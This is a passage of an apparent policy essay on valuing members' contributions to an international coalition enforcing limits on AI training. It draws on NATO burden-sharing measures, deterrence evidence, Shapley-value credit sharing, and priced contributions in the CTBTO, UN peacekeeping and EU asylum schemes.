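Output measures have denominators too, and critics of the 2 percent target disagree about which to use. Cooper and Stiles (2021), in *Who commits the most to NATO?*, adjust deployments outside the NATO area for population. Deni objects that this hides the effort of a country with a small army that sends much of it abroad. But dividing by the size of the army penalizes a country for having a larger one. If two countries with equal populations each send 500 soldiers, one from an army of 10,000 and the other from an army of 50,000, the first scores 5 percent and the second 1 percent, even though the second has 40,000 more soldiers ready to defend the alliance.

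### Does spending predict contributions to missions?

The choice between input and output measures hardly matters if countries that spend enough also contribute enough. Deni tested whether they do in three operations: the Afghanistan mission in August 2011, the peacekeeping force in Kosovo from 2012 to 2020, and the battlegroups on NATO's eastern flank from 2017 to 2022. All three relied mainly on land forces, which nearly every member has.

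Deni compared each ally's share of the troops in the Afghanistan mission with its share of all NATO forces, using spending figures from three years earlier because spending takes time to have an effect. If spending predicts contributions, an ally that met the 2 percent or the 20 percent guideline would have sent more than its share, and one that met neither would have sent less. Sixteen of 24 allies fitted this prediction. Seven of the other eight met at least one guideline but sent less than their share. Tossing a coin for each ally would give 16 or more matches about 8 percent of the time, so the evidence that spending predicts contributions is at best suggestive.

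Deni then calculated correlations for the non-American allies in all three operations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means two quantities have no straight-line relationship. Neither defence spending as a share of GDP nor equipment as a share of defence spending correlated strongly with an ally's share of the troops in any operation. An ally's share of NATO's total defence spending correlated strongly with its troop share in Afghanistan and on the eastern flank. For Kosovo, with more than 240 data points, no input had even a moderate correlation. Deni concludes that meeting the guidelines is a weak indicator of who contributes.

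The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare a measure of effort with one that depends mostly on a country's size. Suppose a large ally spends 1.5 percent of GDP on defense and sends 5 percent of its 100,000 soldiers, while a small ally spends 3 percent and sends 10 percent of its 5,000. The small ally makes twice the effort, but by Deni's measure the large ally contributes ten times as much, because it supplies 5,000 of the 5,500 troops. A test of effort would divide the troops each ally sends by the size of its army, as CSIS does. The Kosovo data also follow about 27 countries over nine years, and a country that sends the same contingent every year adds little evidence after the first.

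The Kosovo result is still a problem for relying on spending figures. Large budgets did not go with large contingents there, even though they would be expected to simply because large countries have more money and more troops.

In *Clearing the Air on Transatlantic Burden-Sharing, Part III*, Becker (2017) found more support for the guidelines with a different test. He used figures for 2006 to 2014 to compare past spending with the share of a country's forces that was deployable or sustainable. Defence spending as a share of GDP three years earlier accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in deployability, while the share of defence spending that went on equipment accounted for 38 percent of the variation in sustainability. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.24 and 0.62, which are weak and moderate on the scale Deni uses.

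Becker and Deni could both be right, because money buys the ability to send troops, but governments decide separately whether to send them. But even the better of Becker's results would be a poor basis for credit. If equipment spending accounts for 38 percent of the variation, it can help forecast what an alliance of thirty countries will be able to do. The other 62 percent is unexplained, so a scheme that credited each country by its spending would often reward the wrong ones.

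### The case for input measures

Defenders of the guidelines reply that the alternatives are worse. Becker, Lute and Webster (2024), in *The Time for Europe to Step Up Is Now*, accept that outputs matter more than inputs but say that outputs are very hard to observe and agree on. A brigade can count as an output or as an input to deterrence. Daniels and Hicks, who want NATO to measure readiness, admit that it has no standard definition.

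Spending is measured in a common unit, and outsiders can check the figures. NATO has published annual figures on a common definition since 1963, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates military spending independently. Becker and colleagues found that the two sets match closely in every decade, with a few outliers, mostly from Greece, Turkey and Portugal. Actual spending data can also reveal errors in early estimates. NATO's early estimates for 2025 put all 31 members with armed forces at 2 percent or more, but ICDS reports that the figures revised with actual data put Czechia at 1.86 percent, Slovenia at 1.57 and Albania at 1.48.

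*Bang for the Buck?* (2026), from the Stockholm research institute ISDP, points out that countries fund soldiers' healthcare, pensions and veterans' benefits through different ministries, and that NATO's definition corrects for only part of this. Two countries that report the same percentage may therefore devote quite different total resources to their forces. An AI coalition would find it harder to correct for such differences, because its members' spending would be spread over customs, intelligence and trade ministries, and much of the intelligence budget would be secret.

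Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for output measures. Deni explains that publishing poor readiness figures could embarrass a government, help Russia and weaken deterrence. By 2017 only Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway had chosen to publish theirs, according to Becker. AI enforcement would raise the same difficulty. If a coalition published the size of the smallest cluster its satellites could reliably find, a cheating government would know to build a smaller one. Members might share such figures among themselves, as NATO's do, but their parliaments and voters would have to trust results they couldn't check.

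Becker and colleagues also test spending against a publicly visible output, aid to Ukraine. An extra percentage point of GDP spent on operations and maintenance, which includes ammunition, was associated with an extra 0.76 points of GDP in aid the following year. This is a fairer test than Deni's correlations because both quantities are shares of GDP. It also exposes a gap in the guideline, since this spending predicts aid but NATO's definition of defence expenditure excludes weapons that go directly to Ukraine.

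The other argument for a simple target is that governments respond to it. Becker and colleagues compare four Nordic countries that faced much the same threat from Russia. After the 2014 pledge, Denmark and Norway, which were in NATO, raised defence spending faster and further than Finland and Sweden, which were not yet members. Four countries are a small sample, and alliance membership brings pressures besides a spending target. But some governments resisted the pledge hard before signing it, which suggests they did not expect to ignore it.

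### Four measures for four AI contributions

The table lists what a coalition could measure for each of the four contributions. It is an inference from the NATO categories; no AI treaty or published proposal contains such a list.

| Contribution | Input | Activity | Output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on covert training runs | Analysts, satellites, budget | Reports sent to the coalition | Hidden clusters whose existence inspectors confirm | No covert training run takes place |
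| Hosting inspectors | Escorts, lodging, operators' lost working time | Inspections held | Sites where inspectors can account for the use of the chips | No prohibited training takes place at declared sites |
| Seizing smuggled chips | Customs officers, scanners | Shipments opened | Controlled chips found and identified | No prohibited training uses smuggled chips |
| Running export controls | Licensing staff, profits given up | Licence applications decided | Chips and machines kept from forbidden buyers | No prohibited training uses hardware that members could have withheld |

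Input measures suit some of these contributions much better than others. Searching cargo takes people and equipment, so a port state that doubles its inspection staff will probably search more. But a small licensing office can block exports of a machine that no other country makes, and doubling its staff would add little. NATO's guideline is at least plausible because all armies need soldiers and equipment. A spending target for AI enforcement would favour states with large intelligence services and undervalue the few that control the chip supply chain.

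Activity measures are easy to record, but contributors can easily satisfy them without helping anyone. An intelligence service can send a hundred reports that repeat what newspapers have already published. Activity measures are more useful when the activity is close to the result. The host of an inspection, for example, mainly has to let it happen. Even then, the coalition would want to know whether inspectors saw what they asked to see.

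For intelligence and seizures, output depends partly on how much cheating there is. A careless intelligence service in a region full of cheats may find more hidden clusters than a thorough one in an honest region. A fall in seizures may mean less smuggling or less searching. NATO partly avoids this problem by measuring forces that could fight instead of battles won. The nearest equivalent for intelligence would be coverage, meaning how much territory a service watches and the smallest cluster it would probably notice there. A coalition could assess coverage even in a year when nobody cheated, but only if the service let other members examine its methods.

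### Why successful deterrence leaves nothing to count

Outcomes would be the decisive measure of members' contributions if a coalition could use them, but Becker explains why NATO can't. Members ultimately want safety from attack at the lowest possible cost, and NATO has so far prevented any foreign invasion. Because that result has stayed the same while spending rose and fell, it cannot show which spending mattered. It also cannot be used to rank members, because they share it. If deterrence protects Germany, Denmark and Greece alike, all three get the same score, whatever each did.

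Attributing the result to deterrence is harder still. Sweijs and Bertolini (2023), in *Dancing in the Dark*, compare the problem to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's silence is the vital clue. An outside observer cannot tell whether an adversary held back because it feared the response, never wanted to attack, lacked the means or had some unrelated reason to wait.

Scholars who study the same crises can disagree widely about whether deterrence worked. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) describes a dispute over cases in which a state threatened to defend another country against attack. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 58 such crises and judged that the threat had worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted their definition but thought that only ten of the cases met it, with at most two successes. The two pairs disagreed about what evidence could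 show that an attacker had seriously meant to attack and a defender to resist.

Fearon argues that past crises are misleading evidence of how well threats work, because governments consider the likely resistance before starting a crisis. If a defender is plainly determined, only highly motivated challengers go ahead, and they are the hardest to stop once a crisis has begun. Credible threats can therefore fail more often than weak ones in the recorded crises, even though they prevent more crises from starting. The same may well hold for covert AI training. Good enforcement would deter all but the most determined cheats, so a coalition that judged its members only by the cases it uncovered might give its best enforcers the lowest ratings.

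A long quiet period provides only limited evidence that enforcement works. Suppose a coalition thinks its enforcement is equally likely to deter a rival completely or to have no effect, and that an undeterred rival would attempt a covert run in one year out of five. Every year would be quiet if enforcement worked, but so would 80 percent of years if it had no effect. If the chance of an attempt is independent from year to year, the probability that enforcement works after *n* quiet years is 1 / (1 + 0.8ⁿ), which is 56 percent after one year and 90 percent after ten.

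The calculation assumes that the coalition would notice every attempt. NATO can rely on noticing an invasion, but the coalition could miss a covert training run. Enforcement that is too weak to deter a rival may also be too weak to detect its attempts. If the coalition would notice nothing either way, ten quiet years leave the probability at its starting value of 50 percent.

Sweijs and Bertolini recommend first showing that the adversary had a plausible motive, the means and an opportunity, and then asking whether it would have attacked if nobody had tried to deter it. By that test, a year without violations is stronger evidence that deterrence worked if the state has 50,000 unregistered chips and a capable laboratory than if it has neither. Evidence that the state decided to hold back would be better, such as a cancelled order for chips or the minutes of a meeting where officials weighed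 the risk of discovery. But governments seldom release such minutes until decades later, and a coalition has to divide its costs every year.

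## Valuing a contribution by the difference it makes

A coalition that cannot prove it deterred anyone may still be able to estimate what one member added. The member's marginal contribution is the difference between the result with its contribution and the result without it. To write this as a formula, let *N* be the full group of states and let *R* be a result function, which gives the result that any group of states could achieve. The marginal contribution of state *i* is then

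*R*(*N*) − *R*(*N* without *i*).

Suppose a coalition's satellites cover 80 percent of the places where a rival could hide a large data centre, and would cover 70 percent without Japan's. Japan's marginal contribution is 10 percentage points, whatever its satellites cost. A member whose satellites photograph only places that others already cover contributes nothing by this measure, even if it spent more than Japan.

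In a perfectly competitive market, a worker's wage equals what the worker adds to output. According to *Individual contribution and just compensation* (1988), many people think it is fair to reward people in line with their contribution even where no such market exists. But this principle is hard to turn into a rule for sharing, because individual marginal contributions rarely sum to the total. The size of the gap depends on how the efforts combine.

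### Sums, best shots and weakest links

Economists had usually assumed that efforts add up, as in Olson and Zeckhauser's model of alliances. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two other rules: best-shot, where only the largest effort matters, and weakest-link, where only the smallest does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three with a city's defences. If the strength of a single wall depends on the total work of its builders, their efforts add up. If attackers can climb the wall at its lowest point, only the height of that point matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

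Suppose three states make efforts of 2, 5 and 9. The table shows the result under each rule and how much it would fall if one state stopped contributing.

| How efforts combine | Result | Lost without the state at 2 | Lost without the state at 5 | Lost without the state at 9 | Sum of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added together | 16 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Best shot | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

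Marginal contributions sum to the result only when the result is the sum of everyone's efforts. Here, the marginal contributions sum to less than half the result under the best-shot rule and to three times the result under the weakest-link rule.

The rule also affects how much free-riding to expect. Hirshleifer found that people fall further short of the right amount under the best-shot rule than when efforts add up, and come closer to it under the weakest-link rule because nobody can leave the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules in experiments where participants moved in turn, and the results strongly confirmed these predictions. Hirshleifer also thought the weakest-link rule explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each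 person doing their duty. The shared danger that Scher and colleagues rely on should therefore work best on states that know they are the weak link.

The weakest-link result can fail when stakes are unequal. In the earlier example, two states with stakes of 10 and 2 supplied 10 units of effort in total when 12 would have been best. Under the weakest-link rule, the small state would supply at most 2 units. The large state would also stop there, since any effort beyond its partner's achieves nothing. Six units each would be best for the two together. The large state would gain by paying the small one to do more, which is a good reason to give credit to weak links that have little stake in the result.

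Todd Sandler and Scott Barrett, among others, later applied the three types to goods that countries share. One country could divert an asteroid for everyone, while eradicating a disease requires action by every country where it still spreads. Applying these types to the four AI contributions is an inference, and none of the four fits perfectly.

Intelligence on covert training runs is closest to a best shot, because inspectors need only one accurate location. But services that watch different regions add to one another's coverage. Sometimes electricity data from one service and a shipping record from another will together reveal a site that neither service would have noticed alone.

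Hosting inspectors looks more like a weakest link, since a developer who wants to cheat can move to whichever country refuses them. But the developer also needs chips, power and engineers there, so a refusal by the United States would open a far larger gap than one by Malta.

Interdiction, which means seizing chips on their way to a forbidden user, mixes the two types. Along any one smuggling route, only one port needs to open the right container. But smugglers choose their route, so the least careful port may determine how many chips get through. Export controls are also mixed. If several countries make interchangeable chips, a buyer needs only one willing seller. But making advanced AI chips requires both lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, so a control on memory can still slow a violator that has obtained the machines.

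*Transnational Public Goods* (2001) analyses softer versions of both extremes, and its examples include monitoring and peacekeeping. In a weaker-link case, the smallest effort has the most influence on the result, but larger ones still help. In a better-shot case, the largest effort has the most influence, and smaller ones add a little. These versions probably describe AI enforcement better than the extremes.

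### Two leads and one port

Suppose that states A and B each have the same tip about a covert training run, and that only C can seize the chips. To stop the run, C must get the tip from A or B and then seize the chips. Let *R* be 1 if the coalition stops the run and 0 otherwise. Without A, C still gets the tip from B, so A's marginal contribution is 1 − 1 = 0. The same is true of B. Without C, nobody can seize the chips, so C's marginal contribution is 1 − 0 = 1. If the coalition values stopping the run at $60 million, C gets credit for the full amount and A and B get none, even though the run would have gone ahead if both had kept quiet.

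This happens because the formula treats every state as if it had joined last. The Shapley value instead averages a state's marginal contribution over every order in which the states could have joined. If *P* is the set of states that join before *i*, then *i*'s Shapley value is the average of *R*(*P* with *i*) − *R*(*P*). Three states can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
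|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

A and B now get $10 million each and C gets $40 million. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, finds the same split in a market for gloves. Two traders each own a right glove and a third owns a left glove. Only a complete pair can be sold, for $1. Perfect competition would drive the price of right gloves to zero because there is one too many. The Shapley value gives their owners about 17 cents each because the owner of the left glove still needs one of them.

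Under these values, each state in a pair would also lose the same amount if the other left. If A left, B and C would have 1/2 each, so C would lose 1/6. If C left, A would also lose 1/6, so neither can claim that the other has more to lose from a break.

### When every state is indispensable

Suppose A knows which port the chips will reach, B knows which container they are in, and C controls the port. The coalition needs all three. Such cases are plausible because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed agreements, says that, for the same reason, verification will probably require international cooperation.

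Each state's marginal contribution is 1 − 0 = 1, so the coalition would owe $180 million in credit for a $60 million result. *The Shapley Value*, from Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's game theory course, uses the same kind of case to show that a group cannot pay all its members their marginal contributions. The Shapley values do sum to the result. The last state to join adds everything in every order, and each state is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3, or $20 million.

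Scaling the marginal contributions down until they add up to the total would give the same answer here, but it doesn't always work. If A and B hold the same lead and either C or D can make the seizure, the coalition could lose any one of the four and still stop the run. All four marginal contributions are then zero, so no scaling can make them add up to the total, but each member's Shapley value is 1/4.

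The method also works when efforts differ in quality. Under the best-shot rule, the efforts of 2, 5 and 9 produced a result of 9. Any of the three states could have supplied the first 2 units, so they share credit for those equally. The two stronger states share credit for the next 3, and the strongest gets credit for the last 4. The values are about 0.67, 2.17 and 6.17. Under the weakest-link rule, each state gets about 0.67, because nothing above the smallest effort improved the result.

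The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that meets all of the following conditions, or axioms. The credits must sum to the result (efficiency). Two states must get the same credit if they would add the same amount to every group of the other states (symmetry). If the coalition stops two separate training runs, each state's credits for the two runs must sum to its credit when both are valued together (additivity). Many accounts list a separate condition that a state gets no credit if it never adds anything.

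Additivity is perhaps the least obvious of the Shapley value's axioms, but *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) showed that a different condition can replace it. Under this condition, a state's credit must not fall if its marginal contribution to every possible group rises or stays the same. A scheme that broke this condition could reduce a port state's credit after the state bought better scanners. Only the Shapley value satisfies Young's condition together with efficiency and symmetry, which is a strong argument for using it if the coalition can work out what each group would achieve.

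### What the coalition would have to know

The coalition needs *R* for every possible group of members. Three states form eight groups, counting the empty one, ten form 1,024, and thirty form more than a billion. The coalition can observe *R* only for the group that actually exists and has to guess it for the rest. Simply deleting a member from the real world gives the wrong answer because it leaves everyone else's behavior unchanged. If C had never joined, smugglers might have sent more chips through its port, and another member might have built up its own customs service. The Shapley value also requires a single number for what each group can achieve, so the coalition would have to put finding a hidden site and seizing 5,000 chips on the same scale.

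Classifying states by role greatly reduces the work. If *n* states hold the same lead and only C can seize the chips, C's value is *n*/(*n* + 1) and the others share the rest equally. A coalition that can't tell whether two or three states had the lead still knows that C's value is either 2/3 or 3/4. But A's value is either 1/6 or 1/12, so the method is much less reliable for contributions that many states can supply.

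By the same arithmetic, A's credit halves when a third state joins with the same lead, although A has done nothing differently. A finance ministry would find that hard to plan around. Members that earn credit from intelligence would also have a reason to keep out countries with good intelligence services. The lower credit makes economic sense because the third lead makes A's less scarce, but a young coalition probably needs new members more than accurate valuations. It could fix the values for several years and accept some error.

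### Effort, luck and position

The Shapley value does not measure effort. C gets four times as much as A, though A may have spent years recruiting a source while C only had to open a container. In another of Shapley's examples, a landlord who owns a cornfield and does no work gets half the harvest if every peasant adds the same amount to it.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the credit is for. A coalition that wants to secure C's cooperation has to recognise that it can't manage without C. If it wants to answer complaints about who is making sacrifices, it should look instead at how much each member gives up.

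Luck is easier to deal with. Suppose A and B search one half of a region each, equally well, and C again makes the seizure. The hidden cluster is equally likely to be in either half. The searcher whose half contains it gets 1/2, C gets 1/2, and the other searcher gets nothing. A coalition that values the search by its expected result, before anyone knows where the cluster is, gives A and B 1/4 each and C 1/2. These shares are the average of the two cases, as additivity requires.

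Varian reaches a related conclusion about penalties. When a system depends on its weakest link, making parties compensate each other for every failure does not generally lead them to make the right effort. A better rule makes a party pay only if its effort fell below a set standard. Under that rule, a port state that searched as many containers as it promised would face no penalty for the one it missed.

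### Gaining credit by becoming indispensable

States can also raise their Shapley values without doing anything useful. C's value is 2/3 while only C can seize the chips and falls to 1/4 once D can too, so C has a reason to block a plan to train D's customs officers. The coalition could reward C for helping with the training, but the reward would have to cover the $25 million that C would lose on each run.

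A and B face a similar temptation. Together they get 1/3 when both hold the lead. If B quietly deletes its copy, A's value rises to 1/2 and the two can split the gain, but the coalition loses its backup. Shapley noted that glove owners on the crowded side of the market could do the same by withdrawing some of their gloves, and called this a common way to support prices.

A participant can sometimes gain by appearing twice. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that where contributions substitute for one another, a participant that copies its resource and splits into two identities never gets less in total. For example, if a coalition gives credit only for locating a site, A and B each get 1/2 for the same lead. If A passes the lead to a close ally that submits it separately, A and the ally together get 2/3. Treating close allies as one participant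 would prevent this if the coalition knew which services shared their material. Shapley found that splitting makes little difference when every participant is small relative to the whole, but an AI coalition would depend on a few large ones.

### A rough guide to rates

Most of these problems are worst when a coalition recalculates credit after every operation. It could instead estimate Shapley values once, by role and for typical cases, and use them to set standard rates, which are prices fixed in advance for each type of contribution and the same for every contributor. This is an inference from the theory, but it fits Shapley's original purpose fairly well. *A value for n-person games* (2009), the online reprint of his 1953 paper, starts from the idea that players should be able to judge what a game is worth to them before they play it.

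Suppose experience shows that two members usually hold a useful lead but only one can make the seizure. A seizure should then earn about four times as much as a lead, perhaps $40 million compared with $10 million. Members would still have to negotiate the actual rates, but the estimate would give them a reason to pay more for the scarcer contribution, even if it cost less to supply.

Fixed rates would weaken the temptation to become indispensable, because C's rate would not change until the next review. But the credits would no longer be guaranteed to add up to the value of the result. If three members supplied the lead and C made the seizure, the coalition would owe $70 million in credit for a result it values at $60 million.

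## Prices fixed in advance in existing schemes

Several international bodies already fix prices in advance for in-kind contributions. Most start from what the contribution costs to supply, which other governments can check, while the European Union uses a price its members negotiated. None tries to estimate how much difference a contribution makes, which is what the Shapley value measures.

### What a price can start from

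Suppose a port state gives an AI coalition a cargo scanner that it bought five years ago for $2 million. The scanner should last ten years from purchase, and a new one of the same kind now costs $2.6 million. (The figures are invented.) The coalition could value the gift in at least four ways.

| Basis | Calculation | Credit | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost | What the state originally paid | $2.0 million | Buying expensive models |
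| Depreciated value | Purchase cost, less the half of the scanner's life that has passed | $1.0 million | Replacing equipment that still works |
| Replacement cost | The price of a new scanner today | $2.6 million | Giving away old equipment |
| Standard rate | $22,000 a month for any working scanner, over the five years left | $1.32 million | Supplying the cheapest model that qualifies |

The largest credit for the same scanner is 2.6 times the smallest, though nobody has lied about it. Governments that sent old weapons to Ukraine have argued over the same choice.

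How the price is set also determines who bears unexpected costs. If the coalition credits whatever a state actually spends, the other members pay for any overrun and the supplier has little reason to economise. If it fixes the amount beforehand, the supplier keeps any savings and absorbs any overrun. A state that expects an overrun will then ask for a high price or decline the job.

### Building a monitoring station in return for lower dues

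The CTBTO has the closest existing model for crediting work against dues. Under its *Financial Regulations and Rules of the Preparatory Commission*, a member that builds or upgrades a monitoring station with its own money can have the agreed cost deducted from what it owes. This is called a reduced assessment, and it follows a strict procedure.

1. The work must already be in the draft budget, which lists the stations that the organisation plans to build, upgrade or maintain, with a cost estimate for each.
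2. At least three weeks before members first discuss the draft, the state sends in a description of the work, a cost estimate and the expected dates. The secretariat forwards the request to every member and checks that the estimate fits the task. It also reports whether the state's own payments are in order.
3. Before members adopt the budget, the state confirms its claim. The secretariat evaluates the cost, taking into account value for money and international procurement principles, and reports how the claims would affect the rest of the programme. If the station is in another country, that country has to agree. Members then decide whether to approve the claim.
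4. The state submits a detailed work plan before it starts. Every six months it reports on its progress and spending.
5. Once the work is finished, the secretariat and the state settle the final cost. The secretariat can't accept more than the amount members first approved unless they authorise it.
6. The credit takes effect in the first round of dues after the secretariat certifies the station. It can cover at most half of the state's dues for a year, and the state can carry any excess into later years.

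Suppose a state owes $2 million a year and members approve a claim for $3 million. If the station ends up costing $3.5 million, the credit is still $3 million, which the state uses at $1 million a year for three years. If the station costs only $2.6 million, the credit presumably falls to that amount, because it is based on the agreed final cost. The state therefore bears any overrun but gains nothing from savings. This protects the other members, but it gives the builder no reason to look for a cheaper method after the claim is approved.

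Requiring the work to be in the budget avoids the problem in the imaginary $1 billion coalition, where crediting one state with $40 million left the others to make up the missing cash. If the CTBTO's budget includes $3 million for a station and a member builds it, the organisation needs $3 million less in cash. The credit replaces spending the members had already agreed to share, so nobody else's bill goes up.

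This arrangement also avoids guessing what a state would have done anyway. The members have agreed that the station is needed and what it should cost, and that they will pay for it if nobody volunteers. A government that would have built the station without credit still gets the credit, but the other members are no worse off than if they had paid for the station as planned.

Certification makes the credit depend on producing a working station, not just on spending. But a station can pass its tests and then stop sending data, as DiNanno complains some have. The procedure also doesn't address DiNanno's complaint about American costs, because it covers building and upgrading stations but not maintaining them.

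The procedure is also slow. The CTBTO adopts its budget for two years at a time, and a state has to make its request before members first discuss the draft. This works for a building that will take several years to plan and install, but it would be useless for a customs service, which can't predict when it will find a shipment of banned chips.

### Standard rates for peacekeepers' equipment

The UN prices contributions to peacekeeping on a much larger scale. It has no army, so countries send their own troops, who bring trucks, generators and field kitchens. The UN reimburses these countries for the equipment in cash rather than crediting it against their dues, but somebody still has to set the price.

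The General Assembly introduced the present system in 1996. For major equipment, such as vehicles and generators, the UN pays a monthly rate for each type of item. It pays only if the item is in its written agreement with the contributor, present, and in working order. The rate is higher under a wet lease, where the contributor maintains the equipment, than under a dry lease, where someone else does. For services that troops provide for themselves, such as catering, the UN pays a rate per person. The 2025/26 budget allowed $429 million for major equipment and $252 million for these services.

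Every country receives the same rates, even though costs differ between countries. The United Nations' *National Cost Data* (2025) compares a catering rate of $28.99 per person per month with the costs that eighteen countries reported for 2024, which range from $14.50 to $54.42. On catering for a battalion of 800, the country with the lowest costs would make a profit of about $139,000 a year, and the country with the highest would lose about $244,000.

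A standard rate is partly meant to spare the UN from auditing thousands of national invoices and to let a contributor that feeds its troops cheaply keep the difference. But countries with high costs have to subsidise their own contributions, so the system favours countries where labour and supplies are cheap. That is efficient if the troops are equally good, but otherwise the UN gets more of what is cheap to supply and less of what it may need most.

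Every three years, a working group of national experts revises the rates using the average costs that member states report. For the 2026 review, 23 states sent in figures and seven more accepted the published rates. Sixteen of the eighteen catering figures were above the existing rate, and their average was 11 percent above it. States that hope for higher payments have a reason to report high costs, but this time the group settled on an increase of only 1.58 percent, according to the United Nations' *Rates of Reimbursement* (2026).

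Some equipment has no standard rate because it is unique, very expensive or of no general type. The UN Secretariat's *Special Case Process* (2025) explains that the contributor fills in a form with the item's fair market value, expected life and monthly maintenance cost. A sensor worth $2.4 million that should last ten years loses $20,000 in value each month. If maintenance costs $5,000 a month, a fair monthly payment would be around $25,000. But the contributor certifies these figures itself, and could raise the payment to around $30,000 by claiming that the sensor will last only eight years.

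An AI coalition would begin with many such special cases, since few governments have lent each other equipment for checking AI chips. The UN's experience suggests that some can become standard items later. The United Nations' *Triennial review of the rates and standards for reimbursement to Member States* (2026) reports that the January 2026 working group recommended fixed rates for 28 categories of ammunition. The group put counter-drone systems, which are newer, among the special cases for now. It also wanted officials to check contributors' evidence of market value and, where possible, to reuse earlier rates or extrapolate from standard ones.

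When a contingent loses equipment to an attack, the UN compensates the owner, deducting what it has already paid for the item's use. UN Secretariat's *Loss & Damage* (2025) describes a flaw in this formula, which is that the longer an item has been out of service, the more the UN must pay when it is lost. In a simplified example with invented figures, a truck worth $120,000 earns its owner $1,500 for each month it is in working order. If an attack destroys the truck after 40 working months, the UN has paid $60,000 and owes another $60,000. If the truck was broken for the last 20 of those months, the UN has paid only $30,000 and owes $90,000. A coalition that lent equipment across borders would need a formula that also makes deductions for wear and for months out of service.

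### Paying for use as well as readiness

Under the 1996 system for reimbursing contingent-owned equipment (COE), a truck that is never driven earns as much as one that carries supplies every day. The idle truck is more profitable, because its owner collects the maintenance payment but spends almost nothing on maintenance. The United States raised the issue in 2023 and proposed payments that would encourage contingents to use their vehicles for operational purposes, according to the United Nations' *Linking COE Reimbursement to Vehicle Usage and Readiness* (2023). The working group asked for a study.

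The result was a detailed proposal, the UN Secretariat's *Linking Reimbursement of Major Equipment to Usage*, which would tie the monthly payment for support vehicles such as trucks to the distance driven.

| Distance driven in a month | Share of the standard rate |
|---|---|
| None, but in working order | 50% |
| Up to 25 km | 60% |
| 25 to 250 km | 90% |
| 250 to 500 km | 100% |
| More than 500 km | 105% |

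The 250 km threshold is roughly the average distance that contingents reported for their support vehicles in the second quarter of 2025. Because the contingents measured the distances themselves, the UN Secretariat wants to review the thresholds once it has data from tracking devices.

The steps create odd incentives. If the standard rate for a truck is $1,000 a month, the 26th kilometre earns $300 and the next 224 earn nothing. A driver could collect 90 percent of the rate by circling the camp for less than a kilometre a day. A smoother scale would avoid the jump but would be harder to administer. Trackers would also help, because they would show that the truck had only circled the camp.

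The proposal for generators looks better. It pays for the electricity they produce relative to their size. A 100 kVA generator, at the assumed power factor of 0.8 and a minimum load of 65 percent, gives 52 kilowatts. Running it for 4, 8 or 12 hours a day gives thresholds of 208, 416 and 624 kilowatt-hours, and the four ranges these create are paid at 60, 80, 90 and 100 percent. A camp that uses 650 kilowatt-hours a day would earn the full rate with this generator but only 80 percent with one three times as large, so contingents would have a reason to bring generators of the right size. Electricity is also closer to what a camp needs than kilometres, which are only a means to something else.

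The Secretariat considered a simpler rule that would pay for equipment used a minimum number of times a month. It would have been cheaper, but contingents would mostly have reported their own use, and missions might have struggled to confirm that the use served any operational need. Measuring use is also not very expensive. Trackers for 6,500 support vehicles would cost about $6.9 million over the first three years, or a little over $1,000 each, and then about $860,000 a year in total. The running costs of the trackers and of meters for 2,548 generators would together be about half a percent of the UN's budget for major equipment.

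Combat vehicles would stay outside the scheme for now because they combine mobile and static roles, which makes their use hard to quantify. For example, an armoured vehicle that has stood at a checkpoint all month may have done exactly what the mission required.

Members have been more willing to accept meters on generators than trackers on vehicles. The UN Secretariat's *Implementation of Passive Vehicle Fleet Management Devices* (2025) reports that the Secretariat first proposed trackers in 2023, to monitor fuel use, and that members asked for more study. In January 2026 the working group agreed by consensus to recommend usage-based payment for prime-power generators and most types of support vehicle. It approved the meters but limited the trackers to a trial in one mission, with volunteer contributors and only if there is money for it. It also added a safeguard to the model so that a contributor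 loses nothing if its equipment stands idle for reasons beyond its control.

The Secretariat had planned to start in the third quarter of 2029, or later if the trackers weren't ready. The vehicle part may well start later, because the trial will report to the next working group, which meets in 2029. The budget committee of the General Assembly took up the recommendations in May 2026. In the United Nations' *Fifth Committee, 30th plenary meeting* (2026), a Secretariat official calls usage-based payment the first major revision of the system since 1996, while the Group of 77, which represents developing countries, promises to examine whether it is fair and practical.

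*Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN's Chronic Liquidity Crisis* reports that the committee adopted a resolution on the equipment review without a vote on 30 June, and the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026) page shows that the full Assembly adopted all the committee's texts the same day. The Assembly presumably accepted usage-based payment, since the working group had reached consensus on it and no delegation spoke against the resolution.

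A fixed price doesn't guarantee payment. At the May meeting, the African Group said that at the end of 2025 the UN owed $482.8 million to countries that supply troops and police, up from $315.6 million six months earlier, because other members had not paid their dues. A credit against dues avoids this risk, since the contributor pays less instead of waiting to be paid. But it only helps a state whose dues are large enough to use the credit, so a country that owes $100,000 a year and lends equipment worth $5 million needs cash.

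### One price for people and money

The European Union's solidarity pool sets a price on contributions that have no natural common unit. Some EU members receive large numbers of asylum seekers by sea, and the 2024 asylum rules require the others to help by taking in some of these people (relocation), paying money, or giving other support such as staff and equipment. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2642* (2025) sets up the first pool, which has applied since 12 June 2026. The members under pressure are Greece, Spain, Italy and Cyprus.

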